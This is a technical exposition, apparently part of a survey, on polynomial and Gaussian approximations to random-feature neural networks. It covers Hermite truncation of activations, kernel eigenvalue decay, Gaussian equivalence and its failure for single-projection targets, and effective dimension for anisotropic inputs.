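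which falls faster than any power of k. The formula is already accurate at low degrees. It predicts that the degree-7 contribution is 0.246 times the degree-5 contribution, and the exact ratio is 0.253.

Adding up the contributions of the discarded terms gives the degree at which a polynomial leaves 1% or 0.1% of a neuron's variance unexplained. The table covers Gaussian inputs in any dimension with first-layer weight vectors of length 1, and inputs distributed uniformly on a circle of radius √2.

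| Activation | Gaussian inputs, 1% | Gaussian inputs, 0.1% | Circle, 1% | Circle, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step function | about 2,580 | about 258,000 | 41 | 405 |
| ReLU | 6 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| tanh | 5 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The ReLU and tanh need nearly the same degree to reduce the unexplained share to 1%. Smoothness matters more at higher accuracy, because the unexplained share falls with degree ℓ as ℓ^(−3/2) for the ReLU and roughly as exp(−π√ℓ) for tanh. For the step function it falls only as ℓ^(−1/2), so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times the degree.

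A kink is easier to approximate on the circle because the inputs are bounded. A Gaussian projection is occasionally large, and a polynomial has to be accurate there too. As a result, a Hermite polynomial of degree k oscillates near zero with a wavelength of about 2π/√k. A degree-k polynomial on the circle can have a wavelength of 2π/k in angle, so it resolves the kink at a much lower degree.

### Taylor series and Hermite expansions

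The Taylor series of tanh is z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − …, and it diverges for |z| > π/2, because the points ±iπ/2 limit its radius of convergence. A standard Gaussian variable falls outside this interval 11.6% of the time. Adding terms therefore makes the average error worse:

| Degree | Taylor: squared error / variance | Hermite: squared error / variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.014 |
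| 5 | 27 | 0.0037 |

The cubic Hermite approximation of tanh is roughly 0.79z − 0.061z³. Near zero it is less accurate than the Taylor polynomial, which has the exact slope there. At z = 3, where tanh is 0.995, the Hermite cubic gives 0.73 and the Taylor cubic gives −6. The same complex singularities slow the Hermite expansion's convergence but don't make it diverge, because tanh has a finite mean square. The Taylor series is the better choice when all projections stay well inside its interval of convergence.

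### Convergence to the Gaussian limit

The decay of the coefficients also affects how quickly a random network approaches its infinite-width limit. If the weights in both layers are independent Gaussians, the network's output tends to a Gaussian process as the width N grows, meaning its values at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. The remaining distance can be bounded by splitting the network at some degree Q. The part above Q contributes at most about its root mean square. The part up to Q is close to Gaussian, but the bound on its error grows roughly as a power of 3^Q, so Q can increase only in proportion to log N.

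The resulting bound for the ReLU falls very slowly, as (log N)^(−3/4). For tanh, the bound falls as exp(−c√(log N)) for some constant c. The bound reaches N^(−1/2) for polynomial activations and for others whose μ_k²/k! falls sufficiently faster than 3^(−k). These rates do not depend on the input dimension.

In low dimension, a different argument gives a better rate for the ReLU, N^(−3/(4d−2)), though for a slightly different random network and in a stricter measure of distance. The rate is N^(−1/2) on the circle (d = 2) and N^(−1/6) in five dimensions. In 100 dimensions it is about N^(−0.0075), which is still about 0.9 at a million neurons, so the logarithmic bound is more useful there.

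### Why the learned function can need a higher degree

On the circle, a degree-6 polynomial captures 99.9% of the variance of each ReLU neuron, but the learned function can still be far from a polynomial of that degree. Large output weights of opposite signs can cancel the low-degree parts of the neurons and leave the small high-degree parts.

The eigenvalues of the kernel determine how far this goes. An eigenvalue is the weight that the kernel gives to one of its eigenfunctions, and on the circle the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines of k times the angle. For the infinitely wide ReLU random-feature model, the eigenvalue at an even degree k is

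κ_k = (2/π²)/(k² − 1)².

Here the shrinkage factor of kernel ridge regression is about nκ_k/(nκ_k + λ). With n = 1,000 and λ = 0.001, it is 0.56 at degree 20, so the fit retains more than half of an oscillation that a degree-6 truncation would remove entirely. In the 100-dimensional example, the fit retained almost nothing even at degree 4.

For inputs on a sphere in any fixed dimension d, Bietti and Mairal show that the eigenvalues at even degrees k fall as k^(−d−2) for ReLU random features and as k^(−d) for the tangent kernel. At odd degrees of 3 or more, the eigenvalues are zero unless the neurons have bias terms. The number of independent polynomials of degree k grows as k^(d−2), so the total weight at degree k falls as k^(−4) for random features and k^(−2) for the tangent kernel. These rates hold when k is well above d. When k is well below d, the total weight falls as k^(−5/2) and k^(−3/2)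 respectively, as in the Gaussian case.

The power series of the kernel in ρ converges more slowly than its expansion in eigenfunctions. As a function of the angle between two inputs, ρ^k is a bump around zero with a width of about 1/√k, so it contains mainly oscillations up to degree √k. An eigenfunction of degree 20 therefore depends on power series terms up to about degree 400. The slower convergence matters when many samples lie close together. For example, two inputs separated by an angle of 0.01 have ρ²⁶ = 0.999, so the terms above degree 26 affect their score almost as much as they affect the diagonal. In low dimension, a constant added to the diagonal of K_n therefore cannot replace the discarded terms.

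### Which functions the kernels favour

The eigenvalues also determine which targets a kernel can fit with small output weights. In the infinite-width model, the size of the weights needed to fit a function is the function's norm. The squared norm is the sum of the function's squared components, each divided by the corresponding eigenvalue, so it is finite only if the high-degree components shrink fast enough. According to Bietti and Mairal, an even function on the sphere has a finite norm in the tangent kernel's space if it has at least d/2 bounded derivatives, or d/2 + 1 for random features.

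Rougher targets can still be approximated, but this requires a larger norm. For an even Lipschitz function (one that changes by at most a constant times the distance between inputs) in d dimensions, halving the largest error multiplies the required norm by about 2^(d/2−1) for the tangent kernel and 2^(d/2) for random features. These factors are 2 and 4 in four dimensions, and 512 and 1,024 in twenty.

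The tangent kernel has an advantage in approximation but is less stable than the random-feature kernel. Moving an input by a small distance t changes the random-feature representation by an amount proportional to t, whereas the tangent representation can change by about √t. Bietti and Mairal found the same pattern when they applied convolutional versions of the two kernels to slightly deformed images of handwritten digits. As the deformation increased, the distance between the representations of the deformed and original images grew faster for the tangent kernel. They also proved that the tangent representation changes at most in proportion to t if the activation is twice differentiable, as the softplus log(1 + e^z) is, and the activation and its first two derivatives have finite mean squares.

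The same pattern holds for other activations. Let s be the activation's smoothness, with s = 1 for the ReLU. In *Beyond ReLU*, the typical function space for random features on a sphere in d dimensions consists of functions with d/2 + s square-integrable derivatives. For the tangent kernel, the number is d/2 + s − 1. *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) gives the matching eigenvalue decay for the tangent kernel, k^(−d−2s+2).

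Numerical evidence for smooth activations is weaker. In *Approximation Results for Gradient Descent trained Neural Networks* (2023), the computed eigenvalues followed power laws for the ReLU and for the ELU, a smoother variant, and seemed to fall faster than any power for the infinitely differentiable GELU. But most of them were smaller than the error from using a finite network in place of the infinite one.

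### How many random ReLUs a Lipschitz function needs

Eigenvalues describe the infinitely wide model. In *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021) studied how many neurons a finite model needs. The model must approximate functions on the cube [−1, 1]^d with Lipschitz constant L to a root-mean-square error of at most ε. Each neuron has a random weight vector of length 1 and a random offset, drawn from a distribution that may depend on L, ε and d but not on the target function.

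Their upper bound starts with a truncation, in sines and cosines instead of Hermite polynomials. If a periodic function f has Fourier coefficients α_K, where K is a vector of d whole numbers, the Lipschitz condition implies

π² Σ α_K² |K|² ≤ L².

Dropping every frequency with |K| > k therefore leaves a mean squared error of at most L²/(π²k²), so a cut-off k proportional to L/ε is enough for a root-mean-square error of ε. Reflecting a non-periodic function makes it periodic. Each remaining sine or cosine varies along a single direction, so it is a weighted average of ReLUs, which a large enough random sample of ReLUs approximates.

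The lower bound applies the counting argument from the quadratic and cubic targets to a large family of mutually orthogonal sine waves. Let Q(k) be the number of points with whole-number coordinates in a d-dimensional ball of radius k. The required width is then

at least Q(L/18ε)/4, and at most a constant times (L/ε)⁶ d² Q(2L/ε)².

With d fixed, Q(k) grows as k^d, so the width is polynomial in L/ε, with an exponent between about d and 2d + 6. With L/ε fixed, the width is polynomial in d, with an exponent roughly proportional to (L/ε)². The width grows exponentially only when d and L/ε increase together.

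Hsu and colleagues also give an explicit function that is hard to approximate, a sine of the sum of several coordinates. In 100 dimensions, a network with fewer than 40,425 random ReLUs will, more often than not, explain less than 94% of the variance of sin(π(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)). In five dimensions, the same formula gives a minimum of only three neurons, which is almost no restriction.

Smoother targets need fewer neurons. If f satisfies periodic boundary conditions and has r derivatives with Sobolev norm at most γ, then (γ/ε)^(1/r) replaces L/ε in the lower bound. With d fixed, the minimum width grows as (γ/ε)^(d/r). The upper bound has the same form with an additional factor of r. All these results concern the average error over the cube. Earlier bounds by Bach and by Ji and colleagues, which control the largest error, are always exponential in d.

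### Exponentially fast convergence and rounding errors

Because the ReLU has a kink, the error of the approximation falls only as a power of N, even when the target is very smooth. With smooth features, it can fall much faster. *Spectral Convergence of Random Feature Method in One Dimension* (Ming and Yu, 2025) studies functions on an interval (−R, R), using cos(ωx) and sin(ωx) as features, with N randomly drawn frequencies ω. If the target is analytic in a strip around the real line, meaning that it has no singularity within a fixed distance of the line, the error is at most of order exp(−κN) for some constant κ > 0. For a target with r derivatives, the error falls as N^(−r). In both cases, the typical frequency has to grow in proportion to N.

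The proof centers on a polynomial approximation. The N frequencies give 2N features, and Ming and Yu choose the 2N output weights so that the combination of features matches the first 2N terms of the target's Taylor series. They then show that these weights rarely become too large.

The features reach this accuracy because they are all close to combinations of the same few polynomials, which also makes the fitting problem numerically unstable. Ming and Yu bound the m-th singular value of the feature matrix, which measures how much the m-th independent direction contributes. When the frequencies lie between 0 and S, the bound falls as (SR)^(m−3)/(m−3)!. With SR = 1 and the other factors set aside, it is below 10^(−16) from m = 22, which is about the relative precision of double-precision arithmetic. Adding more than about twenty features therefore adds almost no new numerical information.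 Higher frequencies raise this limit, as does splitting the interval into patches with their own features, since J patches provide roughly J times as many usable directions.

Tanh features behave similarly. In one dimension, their singular values decay exponentially when SR < π/2, because every projection then lies within the interval where the Taylor series of tanh converges. A few powers of x therefore nearly reproduce all the features.

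Ming and Yu (2026), in *Spectral Convergence of Random Feature Method in Multiple Dimensions*, extended the rates to d dimensions. They draw the frequencies from a distribution that favours the features most useful for the target class. With N features, the error falls, up to logarithmic factors, as exp(−cN^(1/d)) for analytic targets and as N^(−r/d) for targets with r derivatives. Doubling the number of correct digits for an analytic target therefore takes about twice as many features in one dimension, eight times as many in three, and a thousand times as many in ten.

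With high probability, one random set of features works for every target in the class, and the same output weights also approximate the target's derivatives. This is useful for solving differential equations, Ming and Yu's intended application. The numerical limits remain in several dimensions, where high-order singular values fall exponentially for tanh features and even faster for Fourier features.

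### Making some neurons trainable

He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, studied networks in which a proportion P of the neurons have trainable first-layer weights and the rest stay random. For ReLU neurons with offsets and inputs on a sphere, the bound on the squared error is, up to logarithmic factors,

(N · [P + (1 − P)/κ₀])^(−α), with α = (d + 2)/(d − 1).

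There are about k^(d−1) eigenfunctions up to degree k, and the eigenvalues fall as k^(−d−2) with degree, so the j-th largest eigenvalue falls as j^(−(d+2)/(d−1)). The exponent (d+2)/(d−1) is 4 on the circle (d = 2) and 7/4 in five dimensions (d = 5), and it approaches 1 as d grows.

The constant κ₀ measures how poorly the random weights match the target class. It equals 4√2 τ(d + 1)/d, where τ is the scale of the random initialisation. With d = 5 and τ = 10 it is about 68, so one trainable neuron counts as much as about 68 random ones. Training every neuron lowers the bound by a factor of about 1,600, and training 4.1% of them achieves 90% of that reduction.

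Training improves the constant in this bound but leaves the exponent unchanged. The bound treats trainable neurons as draws from the best distribution for the entire class of targets, so it omits any gain from adapting to a particular target. He and colleagues also trained networks with up to 15 layers. In most of the configurations they tested, the training loss fell steeply when a small share of neurons became trainable, then levelled off.

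### Smoothness and dimension together

Take a target on the sphere with r derivatives and cut its expansion at degree ℓ. The root-mean-square error is about ℓ^(−r), and the truncated target is a combination of roughly ℓ^(d−1) polynomials. Its norm in the random-feature space stays bounded if

r ≥ d/2 + s,

where s is the smoothness of the activation. For the ReLU, this requires 2.5 derivatives in three dimensions and 6 in ten. For the tangent model, the requirement is one derivative lower.

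When the target has fewer than d/2+s derivatives, the norm grows as ℓ^(d/2+s−r). For a target with three derivatives, ten input dimensions and a ReLU, halving the error doubles the norm and multiplies the number of polynomials by eight. A smoother activation makes each neuron easier to approximate with a polynomial, but it also raises s, which makes rough targets harder to fit. With tanh, no finite number of derivatives guarantees a bounded norm.

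These powers describe degrees well above d. For degrees well below d, the degree rule applies, and the smoothness of the activation matters much less because the model cannot reach the degrees at which a kink and a smooth curve differ.

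## Replacing the discarded terms with noise

Deleting the discarded terms changes how a random-feature model fits its training data. Random noise of the same variance can replace them, because in high dimension the terms' values at different inputs are nearly uncorrelated. This adds a constant to the diagonal of a kernel matrix, and in a network of finite width it gives each neuron its own noise. The replacement accounts for the peak in the error at N = n, but it can be inaccurate when N and n are both near d².

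### Nearly perpendicular inputs

For inputs uniform on a sphere, K_n is close to its terms up to degree ℓ plus γI. Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Overparameterized Random Feature Regression with Nearly Orthogonal Data*, prove a version for any fixed dataset whose inputs are nearly perpendicular, without assuming a distribution. All inputs have the same length, and ρ_ij is the cosine of the angle between inputs i and j. Near-orthogonality at degree ℓ means that

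Δ_ℓ = √( Σ_{i≠j} ρ_ij^(2ℓ+2) )

is small. A higher power shrinks the cosines more, so a dataset with larger cosines needs a higher ℓ. Wang and Zhu take the smallest ℓ for which Δ_ℓ tends to zero as the dataset grows.

The error bound comes from comparing the matrices entry by entry. On the diagonal, the truncated kernel plus γI agrees with K_n exactly. Off the diagonal, the missing part is Σ_{k>ℓ} (μ_k²/k!) ρ_ij^k. Every power in this sum is at most |ρ_ij|^(ℓ+1) in size, so the whole sum is at most γ|ρ_ij|^(ℓ+1). The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix cannot exceed the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which gives

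‖K_n − (terms up to degree ℓ) − γI‖ ≤ γΔ_ℓ.

Wang and Zhu's published bound has the same dependence on the data but a larger constant, √2 times the square root of E[σ(z)⁴], and it requires that no cosine exceed 0.71 in absolute value. They give an example showing that the dependence on Δ_ℓ cannot be improved in general. In it, all pairs have the same |ρ|, ℓ is odd, and the activation is a polynomial of degree ℓ + 1, so the missing entries all have the same sign and add up instead of cancelling.

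For random directions in d dimensions, ρ² averages 1/d, so Δ_ℓ is of order n·d^(−(ℓ+1)/2). With n = d^q, it tends to zero as d grows if ℓ ≥ ⌊2q⌋. Wang and Zhu write 2⌊q⌋, which is too low at q = 1.5, for example. On the sphere, the degree rule needs only ⌊q⌋. The general bound needs about twice the degree because it adds the entries' absolute values, ignoring cancellation between entries of opposite sign.

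### A worked example

Wang and Zhu tested the approximation on a degree-5 polynomial activation whose nonlinear part is mostly above degree 2. They used 1,000 random inputs in 500 dimensions, where the cosine between two inputs is typically 0.045. The table splits the kernel's entries by degree.

| Degree | Diagonal entry | Typical off-diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.0075 |
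| 2 | 0.111 | 0.00022 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.0000025 |
| 4 | 0.444 | 0.0000018 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.000000045 |

Truncating at degree 2 removes 0.72 of the 2 in each diagonal entry and about four millionths from a typical off-diagonal entry. The replacement kernel is therefore 1 + ρ/6 + ρ²/9, with 0.72 added on the diagonal. Δ_2 is about 0.34, so the bound on the error is 0.25. The amounts removed from the off-diagonal entries have a Frobenius norm of only about 0.021, or 3% of the 0.72.

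With 1,000 inputs in 500 dimensions, even the degree-2 part is close to a multiple of the identity, so the linear part of the fit has a ridge of about 0.11 + 0.72 = 0.83. Leaving out the 0.72 would reduce the ridge to about 0.11 and change the fit considerably.

The kernel matrix covers only the training inputs, so for the truncated model to predict as well as the full one, a new input must also be nearly perpendicular to them. Wang and Zhu prove that when this holds and the target is a single neuron with a random direction, the two test errors differ by an amount proportional to Δ_ℓ, computed with the new input included. The part of the target above degree ℓ stays unlearned. Their results on training error and leave-one-out cross-validation need no assumption about how the labels arise, so the truncated kernel can also help choose the penalty.

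These results also require the network's width N to be much larger than the sample size n, because the gap in test error between the network and its infinite-width kernel is of order √(n/N), up to logarithms. In simulations with random inputs, the gaps in training, cross-validation and test error shrank at least as fast as 1/√N. The rate was similar for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 800 randomly chosen features per image. Wang and Zhu left open which real datasets have inputs close enough to orthogonal for their theory. Near-duplicates are an obstacle, since a single pair of inputs with a cosine of 0.9 makes Δ_2 larger than 1.

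### Giving each neuron its own noise

When N, n and d grow in proportion, the network is too narrow for its kernel to settle at the infinite-width value. Mei and Montanari worked in this regime, where the model can learn only the linear part of a target. Their replacement acts on the neurons themselves. With first-layer weights of length 1, the output of neuron j becomes

φ_j = μ_0 + μ_1 w_j·x + √γ e_j, where γ = Σ_{k≥2} μ_k²/k!,

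and e_j is a standard Gaussian variable, drawn afresh for every neuron and every input. For the ReLU, γ is 0.091 and the replacement is 0.40 + 0.5 w_j·x + 0.30 e_j. The output weights are then fitted to these noisy linear features exactly as before. Gaussian equivalence is the result that, as N, n and d grow, this linear model has the same training and test errors as the original nonlinear one.

The replacement looks drastic, because the nonlinear part of a neuron is a fixed function of the input and contains no randomness. What makes it work is that different neurons have nearly uncorrelated nonlinear parts. For neurons i and j, the covariance of these parts over Gaussian inputs is

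Σ_{k≥2} (μ_k²/k!) (w_i·w_j)^k,

which is of order 1/d for random weights. For the ReLU at d = 100, the correlation is typically below 0.01. The N×N matrix of these covariances is therefore close to γI, for the same reason that the discarded part of K_n is, with weight vectors in place of inputs. (The covariances have a small positive average, which acts like a slight change in the constant μ_0.)

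Matching covariances is enough for squared loss, but other losses depend on the whole distribution of the prediction. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved more generally that nonlinear features and their Gaussian replacements give equivalent training and test errors. The result covers convex training losses, according to the review in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features* (2026). The proof replaces the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones, one training input at a time, and uses a central limit theorem to bound the change at each step. The prediction a_1σ(w_1·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x) is a sum of many weakly dependent terms, so it is nearly Gaussian as long as no small group of terms dominates.

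*Anisotropic local law for non-separable sample covariance matrices* (2026) gives a stronger version for matrix inverses like those in ridge regression. It approximates such an inverse by a fixed matrix that depends only on the means and covariances of the features.

### The cost of noisy features

In the Gaussian model the test error has a simple form. For a linear target β·x and output weights a_1, …, a_N, the average squared error over new inputs is

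|β − μ_1 Σ a_j w_j|² + μ_0² (Σ a_j)² + γ Σ a_j².

The first two terms measure how well the linear part of the network matches the target. The last comes from the discarded terms and penalizes large output weights even when they reproduce the target's linear coefficients perfectly.

As in the error formula for sample sizes near a power of d, the part of the target that the model can't learn counts both as extra label noise and as an error that remains. Mei and Montanari's formula is

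test error = F² B + (τ² + F_*²) V + F_*²,

where F² is the variance of the target's linear part, F_*² that of its nonlinear part, and τ² that of the label noise. The factors B and V depend on N/d, n/d, the penalty and the activation.

They proved this for random nonlinear functions and checked it on fixed ones, using ReLU neurons, d = 100 and n = 300. One target was x_1 with label noise of variance 0.5. The other two, x_1 + (x_1² − 1)/2 and x_1 + x_1x_2/√2, had no label noise but had a nonlinear part of variance 0.5. The errors in predicting new labels were nearly equal for the three targets at every width, as the formula predicts.

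### The error peak at N = n

The noise also explains why the error peaks at N = n when the labels are exact and the target is linear. Suppose that N is below n and that there is no ridge penalty. With unlimited data, the best output weights would still leave a squared error A, because the noise in the features prevents a perfect match. For a linear target of variance 1, Mei and Montanari's formulas reduce to an equation for A:

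1/A = 1 + (μ_1²/γ)(N/d − 1 + A).

In the Gaussian model, the part of the target that the best weights miss is independent of the features, so the fit treats it as label noise of variance A. Ordinary least squares with N Gaussian features and n samples then has the error

A · n/(n − N) + τ² · N/(n − N).

Both terms grow without limit as N approaches n. At that point the model has just enough weights to fit every label, and the weights must be very large to do so. With more neurons than samples, many choices of weights fit the labels, and the fit uses the smallest. These weights shrink as N grows, which reduces γ Σ a_j².

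The table shows errors computed from Mei and Montanari's formula for the ReLU with d = 100, n = 300 and a penalty that tends to zero. The target is linear with variance 1, and the errors are measured against the true function, so they exclude the label noise.

| Neurons N | Error, exact labels | Error, label noise of variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| 270 | 1.63 | 6.13 |
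| 300 | diverges | diverges |
| 330 | 1.48 | 6.64 |
| 600 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 3,000 | 0.044 | 0.26 |
| far above n | 0.028 | 0.19 |

Even with exact labels, the model at 270 neurons does worse than predicting zero everywhere, which has an error of 1. By contrast, the peak in standard linear regression on clean features comes entirely from label noise.

A very wide network doesn't always need a ridge penalty, because the discarded terms already supply a ridge of γ. The fit is linear ridge regression with total penalty λ + γ and kernel weight μ_1². When all directions of the target are equally likely, the best choice satisfies

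(λ + γ)/μ_1² = noise variance / linear signal variance,

where the noise variance includes the nonlinear part of the target. The required λ is positive only if the ratio of signal to noise is below μ_1²/γ, which is 2.75 for the ReLU. Above that ratio the discarded terms already regularise more than the data call for, and the best penalty is zero. Mei and Montanari's critical ratio simplifies to exactly μ_1²/γ, although the inequalities in their formal statement are printed the wrong way round.

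### Width and sample size near d²

With N and n near d², the model can also learn the quadratic part of the target. The natural substitute keeps the linear part, replaces the quadratic part with Gaussian variables of the same covariance, and treats degree 3 and above as noise:

φ_j = μ_0 + μ_1 w_j·x + (μ_2/√2) q_j·h + √γ e_j.

Here γ covers only the terms of degree 3 and above. The vector h has d(d+1)/2 independent standard Gaussian entries, one for each quadratic polynomial (x_a² − 1)/√2 or x_a x_b. The vector q_j holds the coefficients of these polynomials in neuron j, w_a² for the squares and √2 w_a w_b for the products, where w_a is the a-th coordinate of w_j. The entries of h also replace the quadratic polynomials in the target, and the target's parts of degree 3 and above become independent noise. At d = 50, h has 1,275 independent entries, whereas the true quadratic polynomials are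 all functions of the same 50 coordinates.

This still works for ridge regression. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) extends the equivalence to N and n that grow as other powers of d. But Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* that the equivalence breaks down for other losses when the target depends on a few projections of the input. The failure comes from the quadratic polynomials, which the truncation keeps. Noise is still a good substitute for the neurons' discarded terms.

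Take a target that depends only on z = v·x, where v is a direction of length 1. Wen and colleagues work through the case (z² − 1)/√2, fitted by ridge regression on all quadratic polynomials. The fitted function is approximately

α (z² − 1)/√2 + (a sum of many small quadratic terms),

where α measures how much of the target the model has learned. The small terms add up to a nearly Gaussian variable. The first term is a single large contribution, so no averaging makes it Gaussian. It has mean 0 and variance 1 before the factor α, like the Gaussian variable that replaces it, but a very different distribution. It never falls below −0.71, it is positive 32% of the time instead of 50%, and it exceeds 3 about 2.2% of the time instead of 0.13%.

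The substitute gives the right mean squared error because it reproduces the means, variances and covariances, and mean squared error depends on nothing else. Classification error depends on how often the prediction has the right sign, so the substitute gets it wrong. Changing the training loss causes a further problem, because the fitted weights then depend on the shape of the distribution. This failure does not arise when N and n are proportional to d, because the model then learns almost nothing of the quadratic part and the large term is absent.

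### When a quadratic target is Gaussian enough

Many quadratic targets cause no trouble. A weighted sum of the polynomials (x_a² − 1)/√2, with weights b_a whose squares add up to 1, has a fourth moment of 3 + 12 Σ b_a⁴, compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian variable. The fourth moment is 15 if the target depends on one coordinate, and 3.24 if all 50 coordinates have weights of equal size, as in the sum-and-difference-of-squares target from the earlier simulations.

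Nualart and Peccati proved that the distribution of polynomials with a single Hermite degree and variance 1 tends to a Gaussian exactly when their fourth moment tends to 3. Wen and colleagues use this condition to separate the parts of the target that a Gaussian variable can replace from those that depend on a few directions. For a quadratic form, the condition holds when the share of the variance contributed by any single eigenvalue of its matrix tends to zero.

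A target can depend on a projection z without having a linear trend in z. For example, z² − 1 has no linear part, but it needs the correction because it is a function of z. A product of z and a polynomial spread over many directions can also need the correction.

### The conditional Gaussian model

The repair is to keep the projections that the target uses and to replace only the rest. For a target that depends on z = v·x, the conditional Gaussian model is

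φ_j = μ_0 + μ_1 (w_j·v) z + (μ_2/2)(w_j·v)² (z² − 1) + (Gaussian substitute for everything else).

The model computes the target from the same z, which restores the dependence between z and z² − 1. The two are uncorrelated, but z determines z² − 1. The original substitute treats them as independent, as they would be if they were jointly Gaussian.

The products of z with the other d − 1 directions also depend on z. At d = 50, they make up 49 of the 1,275 quadratic polynomials. The model replaces them with independent Gaussian variables anyway, and Wen and colleagues prove that this does not affect the limiting errors. For a target with s projections, the model keeps the projections and the s(s+1)/2 quadratic polynomials in them, so two projections give three quadratics. The remaining high-dimensional part is Gaussian, so standard tools still reduce the training and test errors to a small set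 of equations.

### What the simulations found

Wen and colleagues compared two targets with identical means and covariances, so the ordinary Gaussian substitute makes the same predictions for both. The first was 1 + √2(z² − 1) + (z³ − 3z)/√6, where z is a single projection of the input. The second was a polynomial with random coefficients and the same variance as the first at each degree. The simulations used d = 50, n = 1,250 and ReLU neurons.

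They trained with squared loss or hinge loss, a common loss for classification, and measured test error as squared error or the share of misclassified inputs. For the random polynomial, the Gaussian predictions were right in all four combinations. For the single-projection target, they were right only when both losses were squared. The conditional model gave the correct errors in every case.

The cause was the shape of the distribution of the fitted function's values. In a histogram with d = 50, 2,500 samples, 1,250 neurons and a quadratic activation, the values were close to Gaussian for the random polynomial but clearly skewed for the single-projection target. The conditional model reproduced both shapes.

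The difference also affects whether a classifier can fit its training data. Wen and colleagues generated labels at random, with probabilities that depended on a function of one projection, and recorded how often some choice of output weights classified all 1,125 training inputs correctly. Across 60 trials per setting at d = 50, the transition from never fitting the data to always fitting it occurred where the conditional model predicted, while the ordinary substitute predicted the wrong location. When the labels were pure noise, the transition occurred at N = n/2.

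The error peak persists in this regime. With d = 40, n = 1,200, logistic loss and almost no penalty, the training loss fell steadily as the number of neurons grew, while the test loss rose to a peak and then fell again. The conditional model tracked both curves.

The proofs cover fewer cases than the simulations. They require a polynomial activation whose linear coefficient shrinks slowly as d grows, which excludes the ReLU. They also require a smooth, convex training loss, which excludes the hinge loss, and a penalty that shrinks no faster than a small power of 1/d. The test-error theorem requires further conditions on the curvature of the loss.

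### When the noise picture may be trusted

The Gaussian substitute is safest for ridge regression measured by mean squared error. There it holds when N and n scale as various powers of d, even for targets that depend on a single projection of the input. It can also stay accurate as the test error tends to zero. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) cites bounds by Defilippis and colleagues whose relative error still vanishes in that case, under suitable conditions.

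For other convex losses, the substitute is reliable when N and n are proportional to d, provided the target is still computed from the true projections. If the label records whether |v·x| exceeds 1, the model should compute the label from v·x, which is already Gaussian for Gaussian inputs. Replacing (v·x)² − 1 with a Gaussian variable would give the wrong error values even at this scale. When N and n are near d², the ordinary substitute is reliable for targets spread over many directions, but a target that depends on a few projections needs the conditional model. Near higher powers of d, the conditional model must also keep higher-degree parts of the target.

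All of these results concern errors averaged over many new inputs. At a single input, the discarded terms have a fixed value, which the noise does not predict. The difference is greatest at the training inputs. With no penalty and enough neurons, the network returns a training input's label every time it receives that input, whereas a model with fresh noise would return a different value each time.

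If the inputs form clusters, a single Gaussian with the same overall covariance can give the wrong error, for instance when the target is correlated with the clusters. Still, numerical studies that Wen and colleagues cite found Gaussian predictions remarkably accurate for real data and for features taken from trained networks. If the inputs vary mainly along a few directions, the substitute needs to be a noisy polynomial instead of a noisy linear model.

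## Inputs dominated by a few directions

The degree rule treats all input directions alike, but real data usually vary much more along some directions than others. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so images differ mainly in smooth, large-scale patterns. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports that these low-frequency patterns account for over 95% of the variation in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. On inputs like these, a random-feature model can fit high-degree polynomials along the high-variance directions but only linear functions, or nothing, along the low-variance ones.

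### Effective dimension

The principal directions of a dataset are perpendicular axes along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. Let v_i be the variance along principal direction i, and p_i its share of the total variance. The effective dimension is

d_eff = (v_1 + … + v_d)² / (v_1² + … + v_d²) = 1/(p_1² + … + p_d²).

The effective dimension equals d when all variances are equal and 1 when one direction has all the variance. Suppose five of 100 coordinates share 90% of the variance equally, and the other 95 share the rest equally. Each of the five has a share of 0.18, and each of the other 95 has about 0.00105. The squared shares add up to 0.1621, almost all of it from the five, and the effective dimension is the reciprocal of this sum, about 6.2.

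This number replaces d in the typical size of ρ, the normalised inner product of two inputs. Let z_i be the coordinate along direction i divided by its standard deviation. For inputs whose squared length is close to the total variance,

ρ = p_1 z_1 z_1′ + … + p_d z_d z_d′.

For two independent inputs, the average of ρ² is p_1² + … + p_d² = 1/d_eff. The typical ρ in the example is therefore 0.40, compared with 0.1 for evenly spread inputs, and its cube is about 0.065 instead of 0.001. The high-degree terms of the kernel stay large away from the diagonal, so an extra ridge approximates them less accurately.

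The expansion of ρ^k shows which polynomials are easy to fit, which the effective dimension does not. It contains every product of k standardised coordinates, each with a weight proportional to the product of the shares. Using direction i once more multiplies the weight by p_i, so each extra degree along that direction makes a polynomial harder to fit by a factor of 1/p_i. With evenly spread inputs this factor is d for every direction, which gives d^k for a polynomial of degree k, as in the degree rule. In the example, the factor is 5.6 for a strong direction and 950 for a weak one.

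### The block model

Ghorbani and colleagues proved a rule of this kind for inputs whose coordinates fall into blocks. Coordinates in the same block have the same variance, and each block is uniform on its own sphere. Each block's size and coordinate variance are both powers of d.

Let D_b be the cost of a direction in block b, and take a polynomial of degree k_1 in the first block, k_2 in the second and so on. A random-feature model with N neurons fits it if

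D_1^(k_1) · D_2^(k_2) · … is much smaller than N,

and fits none of it if the product is much larger. For a width of N = d^g and costs D_b = d^(c_b), the condition is c_1k_1 + c_2k_2 + … < g. Kernel ridge regression obeys the same rule with the number of samples n in place of N.

Each neuron in the tangent model multiplies σ′(w·x) by a trainable linear function of the input, which can point in any direction. This linear function can supply one factor of a polynomial, so the σ′ terms only need to supply the others. Each factor requires some number of neurons, and the model fits the polynomial if the product of these numbers, leaving out the largest, is much smaller than N.

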